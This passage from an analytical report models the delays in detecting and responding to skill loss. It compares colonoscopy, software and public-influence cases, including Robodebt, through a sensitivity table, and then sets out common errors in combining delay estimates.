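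These columns have to be read downwards because the speed of the loss sets both A and S. D is 9.1, 13.8 and 22.2 years, while S is 5, 10 and 20 years. At every speed, the public begins two to four years too late and therefore also finishes too late. These figures depend on an index that nobody has built.

### Which delay matters most

Halving each quantity in turn, with the others at their middle values, shows where a better estimate or an earlier test would matter most.

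| Case | D and S | D + R and N | Verdict | What halving changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | 6.4 and 20 | 7.4 and 10 | Begins and finishes in time | Halving N makes it finish 2.4 years late |
| Software | 10 and 12 | 12 and 10 | Begins in time, finishes two years late | Halving B makes it finish in time; halving S makes it begin too late |
| Public influence | 13.8 and 10 | 23.8 and 3 | Begins and finishes too late | No single halving makes it begin or finish in time |

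For software, halving B from five years to two and a half brings D + R down to 9.5 years. Halving A, C or R isn't enough. The firm can also shorten B more easily than the rest, because a yearly unaided test that detects four losses in five would bring it down to about nine months. (Shortening A would bring the evidence forward too, but only by making people lose the skill faster.)

For public influence, halving both B and C would reduce D to 9.4 years, just under the S of ten years. The Royal Commission thought a shorter C was possible in Robodebt's case. If the responsible minister had asked for legal advice in early 2017, the scheme would probably have ended then, according to The New Daily (2023). But even if C were only three months, D would still be 10.2 years, because confirming the loss with the index would take so long.

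### Errors in combining delays

The easiest mistake is to add delays that overlap. Confirming a fall of one point a year takes 9.9 years, counted from the start of the decline. Adding the five years of A to this figure counts them twice and gives a D of 18.8 years instead of 13.8. The Polish study's 45 months already include A, B and C up to publication, so they can't be used as an estimate of C alone.

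Another mistake is to treat the slowest statistic as the first warning. The next results from the adult skills survey may not appear until about 2034, but an employer's own test or a customer complaint could reveal a loss years earlier. B ends with whichever comes first. If outages and audits each independently expose a loss once every four years on average, the average wait for the first of them is two years. But an early warning doesn't guarantee early action. Officials continued with Robodebt even though they had timely warning from its pilot.

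Using one decay rate for every skill can hide the loss that matters most. The Boeing 747 pilots, for example, were much better at hand-flying than at navigating unaided. If a job needs three skills at once, and people lose them after one, four and ten years, they can no longer do the job after one year, even though the average is five.

Combining every pessimistic value exaggerates the danger. If A, B and C are independent and each has a 10% chance of reaching its high value, the chance that all three do is one in a thousand. They may not be independent, because an employer that never tests its staff may also be slow to believe bad news.

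N is an average, so the need can arise before D + R has passed, even in a case that meets the test. Colonoscopy meets it, with a D + R of 7.4 years against an N of ten years. But an N of ten years corresponds to a 10% chance each year, which makes the chance that the need arises within 7.4 years about 54%. For software, halving B changes the result from late to on time but lowers that chance only from 72% to 63%.
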